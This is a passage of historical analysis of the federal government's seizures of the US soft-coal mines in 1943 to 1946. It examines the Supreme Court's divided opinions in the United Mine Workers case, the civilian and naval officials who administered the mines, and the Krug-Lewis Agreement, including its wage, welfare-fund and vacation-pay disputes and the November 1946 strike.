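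The justices also drew opposite conclusions from the union contract. The government had never bargained collectively with its own workers over their terms of employment. Frankfurter took this as a sign that the miners, who had bargained for theirs, were not government employees in the ordinary sense. Black and Douglas reasoned from the same fact that Congress could not have had disputes with government workers in mind when it passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act.

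Justice Wiley Rutledge, in a dissent that Murphy joined, accepted that the government had ultimate control. In a footnote he explained that a seizure without it would have been "one-sided," because it would have worked only against the management and owners. But he did not think the power to control a mine included the power to obtain an injunction against its workers. In 1943 Congress had considered giving the government that remedy, and the Senate had voted it down. The justices therefore disagreed less about how much control the government had than about its legal consequences.

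### Counting the votes

Only Justices Stanley Reed and Harold Burton joined Vinson's opinion in full. The nine justices took the following positions on the two questions.

| Justices | Did the Norris-LaGuardia Act bar the injunction? | Were the miners government employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinson, Reed, Burton | No | Yes, for the purposes of this case |
| Black, Douglas | No | Yes |
| Jackson | Yes | Probably yes, but he did not say so |
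| Frankfurter | Yes | Not in the usual sense; a hybrid |
| Murphy | Yes | No |
| Rutledge | Yes | He did not decide, but refused to read the term into the statute |

The opinions confirm that the vote on the injunction was five to four. EBSCO, a library database company, gives it as seven to two in its research guide to the U.S. Supreme Court decision, but that was the vote to uphold the contempt convictions. Frankfurter and Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions even though they thought the Act barred the injunction.

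Wieck counted six votes to two for the view that the miners had become federal employees, with Rutledge expressing no opinion. The sixth vote, Jackson's, is uncertain. He wrote only one sentence, joining Vinson's opinion "except as to the Norris-LaGuardia Act." Vinson discussed the miners' status entirely within his treatment of that Act, so Jackson may have meant to exclude that discussion too. Five justices clearly held that the miners were government employees, and three of them limited that holding to the case before them.

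### The operators' complaint

On May 30, 1946, the day after Krug and Lewis signed their agreement, the operators protested to Krug that it was unfair and ruinous to the industry. They objected to the compulsory safety code, the powers of the miners' safety committees, the overtime pay, and having no say in choosing the operators' member of the board that would run the welfare fund.

Their case grew stronger over the following months. In June the operators sued to stop the government from making an agreement with the union covering supervisors and clerical workers. Lawyers for the Justice Department and the union jointly asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the court ruled against the operators. In October an Illinois arbitrator's award on vacation pay came before Captain N. H. Collisson, the naval officer who was then Coal Mines Administrator. The award entitled miners who had changed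 jobs during the year to a share of their $100 vacation payment from each employer. Collisson applied it to every soft-coal mine in government hands. The National Coal Association, a trade body, called this "unwarranted and illegal."

When talks with the union reopened on November 1, the operators' negotiating committee denounced "a few powerful politicians" for making important decisions "without consulting the owners of the mines." The owners had good reason to object, since they were paying. The welfare fund, for example, had accumulated $13.5 million by February 1947, all from payments on coal that the companies had mined with their own money. Officials did not have to pay for a settlement, so they had less reason than a company president to resist the union.

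Officials did sometimes consult the owners. The committee that advised on the safety code had two members from the industry, two from the union and one from the Coal Mines Administration, and the negotiations took eight weeks. Some rulings also favored the companies. The union wanted payments to the welfare fund calculated on coal as it came out of the mine, before cleaning and screening. Officials used railroad weights instead, which would normally be lower. Collisson's decision on vacation pay reversed an earlier instruction to managers to deny the payments. In November, Krug and the operators agreed on his plan for returning the mines before he showed it to Lewis.

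The operators also disagreed among themselves. At a conference in September 1946, the northern operators were willing to negotiate on the basis of the safety code, the welfare fund and a union for supervisors, while the southern operators opposed all three. If Krug had tried to get the owners' consent, he would have had to choose which owners to listen to.

The operators' complaint helped the government in court. Vinson cited their opposition to the Krug-Lewis Agreement as evidence that the government had replaced them as employer. He would have had a much harder time making that argument if officials had needed the owners' permission for each term.

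### The union's claim on the government

In September 1946 Lewis said the government had not consulted the union about taking the mines and could return them the next day if it liked. But he wanted the government to honor its contract while it kept them. In November he refused to negotiate with the operators because the government had made the agreement and, in his view, was responsible for carrying it out.

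The agreement gave Lewis good grounds for holding the government responsible, especially for safety. The Administrator promised to put the Federal Mine Safety Code into effect. When inspectors reported a violation, he was to take "appropriate action," which could include disciplining or replacing the operating manager. He made a similar promise about workers' compensation and added that he could shut a mine down. By signing, Krug accepted duties to the miners that he could not meet simply by pointing out that a company president was in charge. After an explosion killed 111 men at Centralia, Illinois, in March 1947, Lewis told a Senate committee that Krug's "criminal negligence" had murdered them.

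In court, however, the union's lawyers argued almost the opposite. They stressed the private managers and the companies' financial responsibility to show that the miners did not work for the government. Brinley describes the union as trying, without success, to keep the rights of private workers while its members were government employees. This assumes that the miners were government employees, which was the point in dispute.

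On Frankfurter's reading, the union's two positions were compatible because the government could owe the miners what it had promised them by contract without gaining every power it had over a Treasury clerk. Lewis weakened this argument when he wrote that the miners "now serve" the government, which went well beyond saying they had a contract with it.

Like the other side, the government changed its description of the seizure to suit its needs at the time. Its lawyers told the courts that it was operating the mines in the same weeks that Krug was telling Lewis it was only a custodian.

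### Two meanings of "operator"

Much of the disagreement between van Kleeck and Vinson comes from their different uses of the word "operate." In the coal trade, to operate a mine was to manage it and make its business decisions. In that sense, van Kleeck was largely right that the owners went on operating the mines. Vinson used the word to mean that the government held legal possession, had taken the employer's place in bargaining and could replace the managers.

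Van Kleeck and Vinson could have agreed on every fact about a decision and still disagreed about who was running the mine. Suppose a mining company's president decided to work one seam rather than another, and no federal official ever mentioned it. Van Kleeck would have said that the company was running the mine. Vinson would have said that the government was operating it, because Krug could have ordered the president to choose the other seam and removed him if he refused.

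The meaning of "operating" a mine determines whom to blame for a failure, and it may determine who pays. Suppose an inspector reported dangerous coal dust in the same mine and the president did nothing about it. If operating a mine means managing it, the failure was the president's, but it was also Krug's if operating means having the power and the duty to step in.

The legal meaning also shows little about how closely officials supervised the mines. A secretary with a dozen clerks could have the same power to remove a manager as one with a thousand mining engineers, but only the one with engineers could tell whether the manager was doing his job badly. Vinson relied on the regulations and the contract, not on evidence of how officials had used their powers.

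### Where the accounts part

Nobody seriously denied that officials had the legal power to direct mining, and even Rutledge thought a seizure required such control. Van Kleeck's description implies that officials rarely gave orders about the work itself, while Black and Douglas treated an unused power as complete control. Choosing between these two views requires knowing whether Ickes and Krug had enough people who understood mining, and what those people told the managers to do.

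All four accounts agree that officials signed the labor contracts, but they differ on how freely officials could do so. Van Kleeck believed the federal administrator was following the owners' policies. The operators said he ignored them, and Lewis said the operators had no standing. The best evidence would be what officials decided when the owners and the union disagreed, and whether those decisions lasted after the owners got the mines back.

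The parties disagreed most about safety. The company president ran the mine day to day, but the Administrator had promised the miners that he would enforce the code. If the owners kept their full powers, they deserved most of the blame for an unsafe mine. The union blamed Krug. Whether the owners or Krug bore more of the blame depends on what officials knew about dangerous mines and whether they could have closed one or replaced its manager in time.

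The last disagreement was over losses and the removal of managers. The regulations put the losses on the companies, Black and Douglas thought the law put them on the government, and Vinson did not decide the question. If the companies bore the losses, officials were setting costs they would never have to pay, as the operators complained. Vinson's argument depended instead on the power to remove a manager, which would have given officials real control only if they were prepared to use it and had someone else who could run the mine.

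## The federal officials: Ickes's civilians and Krug's naval officers

Ickes relied on officials who had regulated the price of coal, and Krug relied on naval officers under an admiral who had built bases and dry docks. Both groups could supervise company presidents, but few of their members are likely to have known how to run a coal company, and neither group could have run the mines without the companies' managers.

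### The price regulators of 1943

Roosevelt created the Solid Fuels Administration for War on April 19, 1943, twelve days before Ickes took possession of the mines. The agency, which Ickes headed, replaced an earlier coordinating office and advised other agencies on the production, price and transport of coal. According to the wartime government manual in ibiblio's *Department of the Interior*, Ickes was also Petroleum Administrator for War, Coordinator of Fisheries and chairman of the National Power Policy Committee, so he must have had little time for the mines.

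Ickes took a narrow view of the task. When the seizure began, an adviser suggested that he could become a national hero by crushing Lewis. Ickes replied that his job was to get coal mined, as Time's *Strike II* reported. On May 17 he told a Texas newspaper publisher, in a letter from the Solid Fuels Administration for War (1943), that the War Labor Board had "exclusive jurisdiction" over the new contract. At that stage he needed labor negotiators less than he needed people who could keep track of several thousand mines.

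On June 29, Ickes created the first CMA and staffed it from his department's Bituminous Coal Division, whose legal authority was due to expire on August 24. He probably chose the Division's employees because they knew the coal companies and would soon have had little to do.

Their experience was in the coal trade. The Division set minimum prices for soft coal and enforced the rules for selling it. Harris's *Mining the Archive for Prospective Research* describes one of its investigations. The Treasury had penalized the Consolidation Coal Company for supplying a federal hospital with coal that left too much ash, and the company then proposed to recover the money by selling some substandard coal at the standard price. In January 1942 the Division sent a compliance officer, Isaac Bradburn, to the company's mine at Eckhart, Maryland, to help determine whether this would evade the minimum price.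 Bradburn reviewed the shipping records, noted how the mine sifted its coal and interviewed a manager, but could not establish whether anyone had removed the fine material from the hospital's shipments. The Division's acting director allowed the company to go ahead if it acted in good faith.

An official like Bradburn could read a coal company's books and tell whether a manager's report of his sales made sense. That skill was useful in supervising operating managers, who had to keep separate accounts and report on the property in their charge. It would not have helped him judge whether a tunnel roof was safe or a mine needed another ventilating fan.

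The Interior Department employed people who could judge such things, but they worked in the Bureau of Mines, a separate part of the department. Van Kleeck noted in her introduction to Wieck's collection that until 1941 the Bureau's staff could not enter a mine without the owner's consent. The CMA's surviving files suggest that it did mostly office work. The National Archives guide lists extensive correspondence and the records of a legal division and a finance and accounting division. It lists no records from an engineering division, although the CMA could have employed engineers without having a division for them.

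Ickes named himself Coal Mines Administrator on July 27, four weeks after he created the CMA. The same day, he gave his deputy all his powers over the mines, so he evidently expected the deputy to do the daily work. The deputy may have been Carl E. Newton, president of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, but the evidence is thin. The National Archives guide does not name a deputy, and Time's *Cleveland Coronation*, which reports Newton's election as the railroad's president, describes him as trained in law but does not mention the mines. If Newton did direct operations, he had experience running a large company that hauled coal, but not mining it.

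Ickes had returned probably 3,300 mines by the time the first seizure ended in October (the number is garbled in the online text of Time's report). The CMA had only begun to close down when Roosevelt ordered the second seizure on November 1, so the second CMA probably had much the same staff as the first.

### The coal distributors of 1945

For the third seizure, Ickes assigned the mines to SFAW employees rather than setting up a separate administration. They worked under the name Coal Mines Operations for about two months.

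The SFAW took over the Bituminous Coal Division's field offices in August 1943. The National Archives guide lists records from about forty SFAW offices. Some, such as those in Altoona, Bluefield and Birmingham, were in or near coalfields. Many others were in cities that used coal but did not mine it, such as Boston, Providence and New Haven, because much of the agency's wartime work was distributing scarce fuel among dealers and consumers. The Kansas office kept mine inspection reports from 1944 to 1946, but most offices' files consist of correspondence and figures on production and consumption.

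The records of Coal Mines Operations consist of correspondence and strike data. Its staff seem to have spent the seizure writing to companies and counting stoppages. That may have been all the seizure required, because the owners' managers were still producing the coal and Ickes mainly needed to know which mines had stopped and why. He apparently thought employees of an existing agency could supervise the coal industry in addition to their ordinary work.

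### Krug's choice of the Navy

Krug could have used the SFAW again in May 1946, since it still had a year to run. Instead he brought in naval officers, with Vice Admiral Ben Moreell as his deputy. According to *Winning Hearts and Mines*, a Navy medical history (Sobocinski, 2021), Moreell was chosen because Truman regarded him as a proven negotiator who had already helped settle a strike at the oil refineries.

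According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *ADM Ben Moreell, CEC, USN*, strikes shut down much of the oil industry in October 1945, and Moreell seized 49 refineries and four pipelines under an executive order from President Truman. He set up a Naval Petroleum Plants Office to run them and restored full production. Sobocinski mistakenly dates the refinery strike to 1943, when Truman was a senator. The citation for Moreell's medal, which Military Times reproduces, gives the number of refineries as 50. It calls him a "brilliant administrator and mediator" and credits him with settling every point in dispute between the companies and the unions before any official arbitration board had reached an effective decision.

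Moreell gave up the refineries in April 1946, a month before Truman seized the coal mines. This timing probably explains why Krug took the rest of his staff from the Navy as well, although Sobocinski does not address the question. The Navy had just run a large group of seized plants with the industry's own workforce, and it could order officers to report within days. Krug had been Secretary for only two months.

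### Moreell and Collisson

Moreell was a civil engineer who had designed sewers for the city of St. Louis before he joined the Navy in 1917. He later wrote a standard work on concrete. From December 1937 he headed the Bureau of Yards and Docks, which built the Navy's bases. During the war he directed a construction program worth $10 billion and founded the Seabees, the Navy's construction battalions, which grew to about 250,000 men. In the memorial essay *Ben Moreell*, Tatlow remembers him as an engineer who sometimes overruled the more conservative engineers on his staff.

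Few people in the country had managed anything as large, and the size of a coal industry with 400,000 miners would not have daunted him. But neither Tatlow nor the Naval History and Heritage Command mentions any mining experience. The closest parallel is his work at the refineries where, as in the mines, it was the companies' own employees who understood the equipment.

Krug signed the agreement with Lewis on May 29 as Coal Mines Administrator and later gave Moreell that title. Moreell appears to have held it when he signed the order on the safety code in July, and he spoke as Administrator at the government's September conference with the operators and the union. By then he was a full admiral, the first who had not attended the Naval Academy. He retired from the Navy on September 30, 1946, and became president of the Turner Construction Company the next day.

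His successor, Captain Norman H. Collisson, had been his executive officer, the second-in-command who runs a naval organization day to day, so he knew the work when he took over. A second Military Times page summarizes the Navy's award to Collisson for service at the mines from June 26, 1946, to May 15, 1947, about six weeks before the government gave up the mines. It also lists an earlier award for wartime service but does not describe that service.

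Collisson, a captain, seems to have had a fairly free hand. Early in 1947 Senator Homer Capehart of Indiana wrote to Krug to ask when the mines would go back to their owners. Krug was touring the Pacific, Time reported, and Collisson answered for him, explaining the government's policy on its largest industrial seizure.

### Boone's survey of the mining towns

The Krug-Lewis Agreement required the Administrator to survey medical care, sanitation and housing in the coalfields. To lead the survey, Moreell asked for Rear Admiral Joel T. Boone, a Navy doctor who had treated three presidents and served as medical officer of the Third Fleet. Boone was inspecting naval medical services on the Pacific coast when the Surgeon General telephoned him on May 26, 1946. He was in Washington two days later, the day before Krug and Lewis signed.

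Moreell told Boone to plan the survey as he saw fit, keep the administration informed and make it "look good." Boone ordered his staff to report by June 3. He formed five teams, each with a medical officer in charge, an engineer who knew housing, a recreation and welfare specialist, and a chief yeoman as clerk. At headquarters he had a housing expert from the Seabees, a statistician and a publicity officer borrowed from the Bureau of Mines. One of his preventive medicine specialists, Commander Julius Amberson, had been a mining engineer before he became a doctor.

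The country had more than 8,000 soft-coal mines, including many that the government did not hold. Boone's teams could not visit them all, so they chose a sample of 260, in 105 counties and 22 states, and concentrated on the six states where about 80 percent of the miners lived. Two civilian photographers, Russell and Jean Lee, also traveled through the coalfields. In captions now at the National Archives, Russell Lee recorded women picking foreign matter out of the coal at a Wyoming mine in July and, in September, a notice to miners in Harlan County, Kentucky, that there was no Saturday work.

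Boone submitted his report in March 1947. Van Kleeck quotes his foreword, which described "many serious deficiencies" in the miners' lives. He recommended prepaid medical and dental care, better hospitals and sanitation, and washhouses where men could change after a shift. The Interior Department's *Medical survey of bituminous-coal industry* (1947) ran to 244 pages plus a supplement on miners' families. Lewis told Boone he had ordered 25,000 more copies, although the report also criticized the union.

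The survey was the naval officers' most distinctive work. Company managers could hardly have done it, because few owners would have paid for an outside study of their own houses and drains, and miners would have had reason to distrust a study the owners paid for. But the survey dealt with life in the mining towns, so it did little to help Krug supervise coal production. Boone could only recommend changes, and the owners and the union would have to pay for most of them after the government left. Sobocinski writes that the report received credit for 13 new hospitals in the southern Appalachians and for better first aid and mine safety, but he doesn't say how anyone separated its effect from that of the union's new welfare fund or the safety code.

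### Officers and mines

The government held about 2,500 mines in April 1947. The National Archives guide does not give the number of naval officers who supervised them or the number of area offices they worked from, but supervision must have been thin. If the Navy had kept a hundred officers in the field, each would have been responsible for 25 mines. An officer who visited one mine every working day would have seen each of them once in five weeks.

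Boone's teams give a rough check on that estimate. The five teams had about twenty members in all and covered an average of 52 mines each. They started in June 1946 and had finished by the following spring. If the visits took nine months, the teams saw about 29 mines a month, and at that rate they would have needed seven years to see all 2,500. An officer checking on a manager could have moved faster than a team studying a whole town, but he would also have had to visit each mine more than once.

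An area officer probably did most of his work on paper, passing orders to the managers and sending their reports to Washington. This fits CMAN's records, in which correspondence with coal companies fills 63 of the 119 feet of shelving.

Besides the area officers, the SFAW's office in Altoona also watched the mines, and it was still sending Washington daily reports on strikes in August 1946, while the Navy was in charge. Harris reproduces one about 118 men at Consolidation's Mine 123 who stopped work on August 6 over the rotation of day and night shifts, which the company still drew up. The mine normally produced 670 tons a day, and the strike was over by the next day. From such reports, Washington could learn within a day that a mine of ordinary size had stopped and what the men were angry about.

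### Naval officers in civil posts

Moreell was on active duty throughout his time at the mines, and Collisson was a serving captain. Since 1870 federal law had barred active Army officers from holding any civil office. The corresponding law for the Navy covered only diplomatic and consular posts, so it did not prevent a naval officer from administering coal mines.

Congress later extended the general ban to all the armed services, and it now appears in section 973 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Without special authority from Congress, a regular officer on active duty may not hold a federal civil office that is elective, requires Senate confirmation or is on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. An admiral would therefore need such authority to hold Krug's post, Secretary of the Interior. An officer may hold other federal civil offices if his service assigns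 him to them. Krug appointed Moreell without Senate confirmation, so a similar appointment would probably be lawful today if the post were not on the Executive Schedule.

### What the Navy added

The officers' clearest contribution was speed. Boone went from a telephone call to a working staff in eight days, and Moreell organized quickly enough to release some mines as of June 3, less than two weeks after the seizure. Ickes had taken two months to create the first CMA in 1943.

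The naval officers had some claim to neutrality, since the Navy did not sell coal and was not a party to the dispute. Boone checked what people told him. When a local union leader condemned a mine he had never entered, Boone threw him a pair of dungarees and made him come down. Boone found a clean, well-ventilated mine, with enclosures where the men could rest. Lewis praised the report even though it criticized his union, which suggests that he considered it fair.

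Moreell's neutrality is harder to assess. He evidently did not want to manage the industry for longer than he had to, and Time reported in the summer of 1946 that he was doing all he could to hurry the mines back to their owners. He also arranged a Supreme Court test case on whether foremen could join a union, which the UMW wanted and the companies opposed. Early in 1947, while the government still held the mines, he became chairman of the Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation, which depended on coal. A clergyman who admired him later called him a vigorous spokesman for "free capitalistic enterprise." None of this shows that he favored the operators while in office, and they had objected loudly to the agreement he helped Krug negotiate.

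The officers had little technical knowledge of mining, and Moreell had reason to know that this was a weakness. The Navy had originally planned to put a regular line officer in command of each construction battalion, with an engineer under him to direct the building. Moreell thought this division would not work, and in March 1942 he persuaded the Secretary of the Navy to let engineers command the battalions. At the coal mines, Moreell himself was in command without specialist knowledge. The company presidents knew how to run the mines, and if one of them told him that a repair would mean losing a week's production, he had to take the man's word for it or send for an inspector from the Bureau of Mines.

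## Who set wages and working terms

Officials took over more of the managers' authority on labor terms than on any other matter. Setting a wage required less knowledge of mining than judging a repair did. In 1943 and 1946, the Secretary of the Interior negotiated with John L. Lewis and told the operating managers to carry out the agreed terms. The managers still decided much about how those terms applied to individual miners.

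### Ickes and Lewis in 1943

By the autumn of 1943, the UMW and the Illinois Coal Operators' Association had agreed on a contract, but the National War Labor Board rejected it. Coolidge (1943), in *WLB Again Turns Down Miners’ Wage Demands*, called the Board a "malicious and contemptible little band." He was writing for a socialist newspaper and was hardly neutral, but he named four members who supported the rejection, including the chairman, William Davis.

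Ickes reached his own agreement with Lewis on November 3, two days after the second seizure began. It gave the miners $1.50 more a day and cut their lunch break from 30 minutes to 15, according to a cable in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age (1943). It also paid them for traveling underground, the provision that Garland objected to at Pewee. The terms applied as long as the government operated the mines.

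The shorter lunch added 15 minutes of work to each shift, so part of the raise paid for extra time. That probably made the agreement easier for the Board to accept, since its formula limited general wage increases. Observers in Washington still expected the Board to reject the agreement and the operators to refuse to sign. The Board approved it within three days, as Papers Past's *Coal Agreement* reported, but wanted clearer rules on pieceworkers' pay and on pushing mine cars underground.

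The operators then began to settle too. More than 230 companies had signed contracts with the UMW by December 3, according to Coal Age (2012), and the holdouts in southern Appalachia and Alabama eventually gave in. Ickes's terms probably served as a minimum, since the union had little reason to accept less from a company than its members were already getting under his agreement. Coal Age also quotes a complaint that the union's officials "were actually rewarded for that defiance."

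In the soft-coal seizure of 1945, the operators and the union negotiated the terms themselves. After six weeks of talks, they signed their first national agreement on April 11, the day after Roosevelt ordered the seizure. The operators agreed to raise pay by an average of $1.25 to $1.30 a day and annual vacation pay from $50 to $75, according to Time's *Labor Deal in Coal*. In return, Lewis dropped his demand for a royalty of ten cents a ton.

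### The terms of the Krug-Lewis Agreement

Lewis revived the royalty in 1946 as a proposal for a welfare fund. In May he asked the operators to pay 7 percent of their payrolls into a fund that the union would run. The operators estimated the cost at $70 million a year and refused. Truman suggested arbitration, but the operators would accept it only on wages and hours. They told him that the other demands concerned the functions of management, and that the industry could not let anyone else decide how many of those functions to give up.

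Krug decided these questions for them eight days after the seizure, in an agreement with Lewis. The table gives the agreement's main labor terms, taken from the text in Wieck's collection.

| Subject | Term | What officials undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $1.85 more a day for all miners, including those paid by the ton or foot, from May 22, 1946 | Seek the federal wage board's approval |
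| Sixth day and holidays | Time and a half; work on the sixth day optional | Seek the same approval |
| Vacation | $100 for a year's service | Seek the same approval |
| Welfare and retirement fund | Operating managers to pay 5 cents a ton from June 1 | Instruct managers to pay; appoint one of three trustees |
| Medical and hospital fund | Trustees chosen by the union to control money already deducted from wages | Direct managers to hand over the deductions |
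| Workers' compensation | Coverage under state law, even where the state made it optional | Direct managers to provide it |
| Grievances | Generally prevailing procedure in districts with inequitable ones | Direct managers to adopt it if the union proved its case |
| Dismissals | Cases to be settled within five days | Carry out the existing rule |
| Fines | None without the Administrator's authorization | Decide whether to allow them |

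Krug signed the agreement for the government, which was the employer but would not pay for the new terms. He promised to direct the operating managers to provide any money or changes in practice the agreement required. The federal wage board and Truman approved the changes on May 31, and federal price officials let the companies charge 40½ cents more a ton.

Krug probably did not bargain very hard over the size of the raise. The 35-hour week in the 1945 contract implies that overtime began after seven hours, so a nine-hour shift would have earned ten hours' pay. The raise of $1.85 a day would then have been exactly 18½ cents an hour, about what federal fact-finding boards had suggested for the steel and automobile strikes of the previous winter. Brinley describes that figure as the pattern for settlements in most other industries.

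Krug agreed to a welfare fund of five cents a ton, which came to about $32.5 million a year at the normal output of 12.5 million tons a week. That was less than half the cost of Lewis's proposal, and the union had to share control of the fund. In February 1947 Krug and Lewis still had not named the trustees, so nobody could yet pay the miners benefits. The money was held in a New York bank in the name of the head of a Navy supply bureau.

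Truman had also seized the railroads that May, and on May 25 he asked Congress for power to draft workers who struck in a seized industry. Brinley thought this pushed the miners toward a quick settlement, which Lewis signed on May 29.

Under the agreement, managers still decided which job a miner had, and therefore his rate of pay. The resolutions that local unions sent to the UMW's October 1946 convention mentioned wages 637 times, and 291 of those mentions concerned the classification of jobs and rates. A local in Eccles, West Virginia, complained that operators listed skilled men as plain laborers and paid them the lowest wage they could.

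Some miners doubted that the managers were honoring the government's terms. A union local at Red Jacket, West Virginia, wanted the government to put in its own superintendents, managers and foremen, which it thought would end the "breaking and violating of our government contracts." These complaints came from one side and were collected before a wage negotiation, but they suggest that Krug could set a national rate without controlling what each miner received.

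### The operators' protest and the foremen's union

The operators' protest of May 30 did not change the agreement, and by September many of them had moved closer to its terms. Charles O'Neill, speaking for the northern and western operators, told Moreell's conference that they would accept the cost of the welfare fund and $100 in vacation pay. He also approved of keeping the nine-hour day while coal was scarce, although the operators had complained about its overtime in May. Edward Burke, who spoke for the southern operators, still called the fund a tax that only governments should levy.

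The operators fought hardest over foremen. They wanted the men who supervised miners to be loyal to management, but the UMW was organizing foremen and clerks through an affiliate. On May 29, 1946, after an election held before the seizure, the National Labor Relations Board certified the affiliate as the representative of supervisors at four Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation mines. Moreell then recognized the affiliate and agreed to new terms of employment for the supervisors.

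Jones & Laughlin sued Krug, Moreell, the union and the Board. This was probably the suit that Wieck says the operators filed on June 13. The company argued that only proceedings before the Board could make a union the supervisors' exclusive representative. It also argued that one union should not represent both miners and their supervisors in a dangerous industry, because Pennsylvania law made some of the company's foremen public officers who had to enforce safety rules.

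The company lost in the trial court and again on appeal. Writing for the appeals court in *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers*, Clark (1946) reasoned that any employer could recognize a union voluntarily, and that the government had the same choice while it operated the mines. The company could not object to the government doing what the company could have done itself. Clark did not rule on whether the Board's certification was proper. On safety, he agreed with the Board that belonging to the miners' union would not make a foreman care less about their lives.

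This ruling went further than the Krug-Lewis Agreement, in which Krug had promised only to follow the Labor Board on foremen. By the judge's reasoning, the government could make almost any labor decision the owner could have made, if it followed the statutory procedure for changing terms. An owner who disliked a decision could withdraw from the arrangement under Krug's regulations and seek compensation, but could not block the decision.

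The Supreme Court declined to review the case on May 19, 1947, as an appeals court later noted in *Eastern Gas & Fuel Associates v. National Labor Relations Board*. By then Moreell was chairman of Jones & Laughlin, the company that had sued him.

### The dispute over vacation pay

The agreement provided $100 for a miner who had worked the full year from June 1, 1945, to May 31, 1946. It also provided "pro rata payments" for men who had started or left a job during the year, but did not specify which employer owed what. The union believed that if a miner had worked seven months at one mine and then five at another, the first company owed him $58.33 and the second $41.67.

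A June 12 agreement between union leaders and Moreell's office gave the union's reading some support. It shortened that summer's vacation to four days because the country needed coal, but left the payments unchanged and referred to "proper proportions thereof to be paid by all operators to each individual."

On June 25, however, the Administrator sent the operating managers a bulletin telling them not to pay men who had left their employment during the year. Under this ruling, the first company in the example owed the miner nothing. Two days later, the union protested that the Administrator had broken the agreement. It told its district officers to bring grievances through the procedure that the operators and the union had set up before the seizure.

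A case from Illinois reached an impartial arbitrator on August 6, and he decided for the miners on August 31. His authority under the Illinois district agreement did not cover mines in Pennsylvania or Alabama, so for several weeks the award did not help miners elsewhere. O'Neill told the September conference that the operators strongly objected to partial payments. Krug met Lewis on October 19 and again refused to change the government's interpretation.

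Three days later Captain Collisson indicated he would apply the Illinois award to every soft-coal district. Lewis then accused the government of breaching the agreement and demanded new negotiations. Collisson applied the award on October 31, probably to remove one of Lewis's grievances before the talks began. The operators accused Collisson of "appeasement" and said the arbitrator was not qualified.

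The managers had little influence on either decision. Officials told them in June to withhold the money and in October to pay it, for a year that had only two days left when the agreement took effect. The old grievance procedure did matter, because it produced the award that Collisson adopted. But he could have confined the award to Illinois, and the companies outside the state had not taken part in the case that settled what they owed.

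### The strike of November 1946

Lewis based his demand for new negotiations on section 15 of the 1945 contract between the operators and the union. That section let either side call a conference on ten days' notice and, after fifteen days of talks, end the contract on five days' notice. Lewis wrote to Krug on October 21, the conference opened on November 1, and on November 15 he gave notice that the agreement would end at midnight on November 20.

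Whether Lewis could do this depended on two passages in the Krug-Lewis Agreement. Lewis could cite the first section, which kept the terms of the 1945 contract except where the new agreement changed them. Krug relied on the opening sentence, under which the agreement covered "the period of Government possession." If that sentence set the agreement's duration, section 15 of the 1945 contract no longer applied.

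Krug had the better argument, partly because Lewis had said in a newsreel when he signed the contract that it settled all the questions at issue "for the period of Government operation." Clark later quoted the newsreel to the Supreme Court (*Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark*, 1947). Clark's advice was less consistent. Wieck records that on October 29, a week before the congressional elections, Clark ruled that the miners could ask to reopen the agreement. On November 15 Truman said that Clark had found no provision for reopening it without both sides' consent.

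Lewis presented his wage demands on November 11, two days after Truman ended wage controls. Clark estimated their cost at $300 million a year, or about 46 cents a ton at normal output. Krug could have negotiated over them, as he had in May, but he called the government only an interim custodian and sent the union to bargain with the operators for up to two months. The existing agreement continued in the meantime. For the first month, the companies could not raise the price of coal from seized mines. Any wage increase the parties agreed on after that would date back to December 16.

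Truman supported the plan in a statement (Truman Library, 1946) but took no position on the miners' demands. He said the government could not replace private management at the bargaining table "without interfering with true collective bargaining." Yet Krug had replaced private management there in May, when he accepted terms that the operators had refused. Lewis rejected the plan and also declined to apply to the federal wage board for changes, the procedure that the War Labor Disputes Act provided.

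On the night of November 16, Truman, Krug, Clark and the President's special counsel decided to fight Lewis in court. The next day Collisson ordered the operating manager at every mine to keep it open and post notices asking the miners to stay at work. The managers could do little else because they could not offer a raise or negotiate over section 15. The miners had already seen Lewis's letter, copies of which hung at or near the mines.

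On November 18 Judge T. Alan Goldsborough ordered Lewis and the union to stop treating the agreement as about to end and not to encourage a strike. They left their notice ending the agreement in force, and the soft-coal miners walked out when it took effect. Goldsborough found both Lewis and the union in contempt on December 3 and fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 the next day. On December 7 Lewis told the miners to return to work under the existing terms until March 31, 1947. They had been out for 17 days and had won no increase. The Supreme Court later reduced the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that it withdrew the notice, which Lewis did in March.

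During the strike, some operators asked the government for permission to fine strikers by the day under a contract clause against unauthorized local strikes. Collisson's office approved "numerous" requests on November 30, 1946, while the government was fighting the union in court. In 1943, officials had stopped Garland from fining his men for a strike that Ickes had just settled. The managers' power to punish strikers therefore depended on what officials were trying to achieve at the time. Under the agreement, the fines were to go to the medical and hospital fund, whose trustees Lewis appointed.

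### Whether possession discouraged a settlement

The events of 1946 give some support to van Kleeck's view that seizure made both sides feel less responsible for reaching an agreement. Brinley writes that the talks slowed in May partly because the operators expected a seizure once Truman had taken the railroads. In September the union could wait for a better offer because it already had a good contract with the government. Lewis came to Moreell's conference without any demands of his own.

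The operators had reasons to wait too. According to Brinley, the government would return a mine to a company that signed a contract with the UMW on the Krug-Lewis terms, but few companies signed. Most wanted to settle the issues of safety and foremen first. In December, after the strike, the southern operators opposed new talks because they hoped for help from the Supreme Court and Congress. They could wait while the miners were producing coal under the government's contract.

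In November 1946, Truman said that the government made its contract with the union only after bargaining with the operators had broken down completely. This was true of the original dispute, in which the operators had rejected the welfare fund and the mandatory safety rules, and neither side had accepted his proposal for arbitration. Bargaining failed before the government took possession of the mines, so possession could not have caused the failure, although the expectation of it may have contributed in the last few days.

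The earlier seizures also suggest that government possession did not generally prevent companies and the union from reaching agreements. More than 230 companies signed contracts with the union during roughly the first month of the second seizure, and the operators and the union completed their national agreement the day after the third seizure began. In Illinois in 1943, the obstacle to a settlement was a federal wage board rather than government possession.

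Government possession of the mines made it easier to go on disagreeing in 1946. It also made a private settlement harder on the operators, because Lewis was unlikely to accept less from them than he already had from Krug. Refusing the welfare fund in a new contract would have meant asking him to give up a benefit his members had already won.

The government's quarrel with Lewis may also have delayed a settlement. Lewis talked privately with several operators during the strike, and by December 3 they were reportedly close to agreement. Wieck cites a New York Post columnist who wrote that the plan collapsed after the White House sent word that Truman wanted no settlement until the court had "slapped down" Lewis. The columnist's unnamed sources are weak evidence, but the story fits Krug's refusal to drop the court case in exchange for negotiations.

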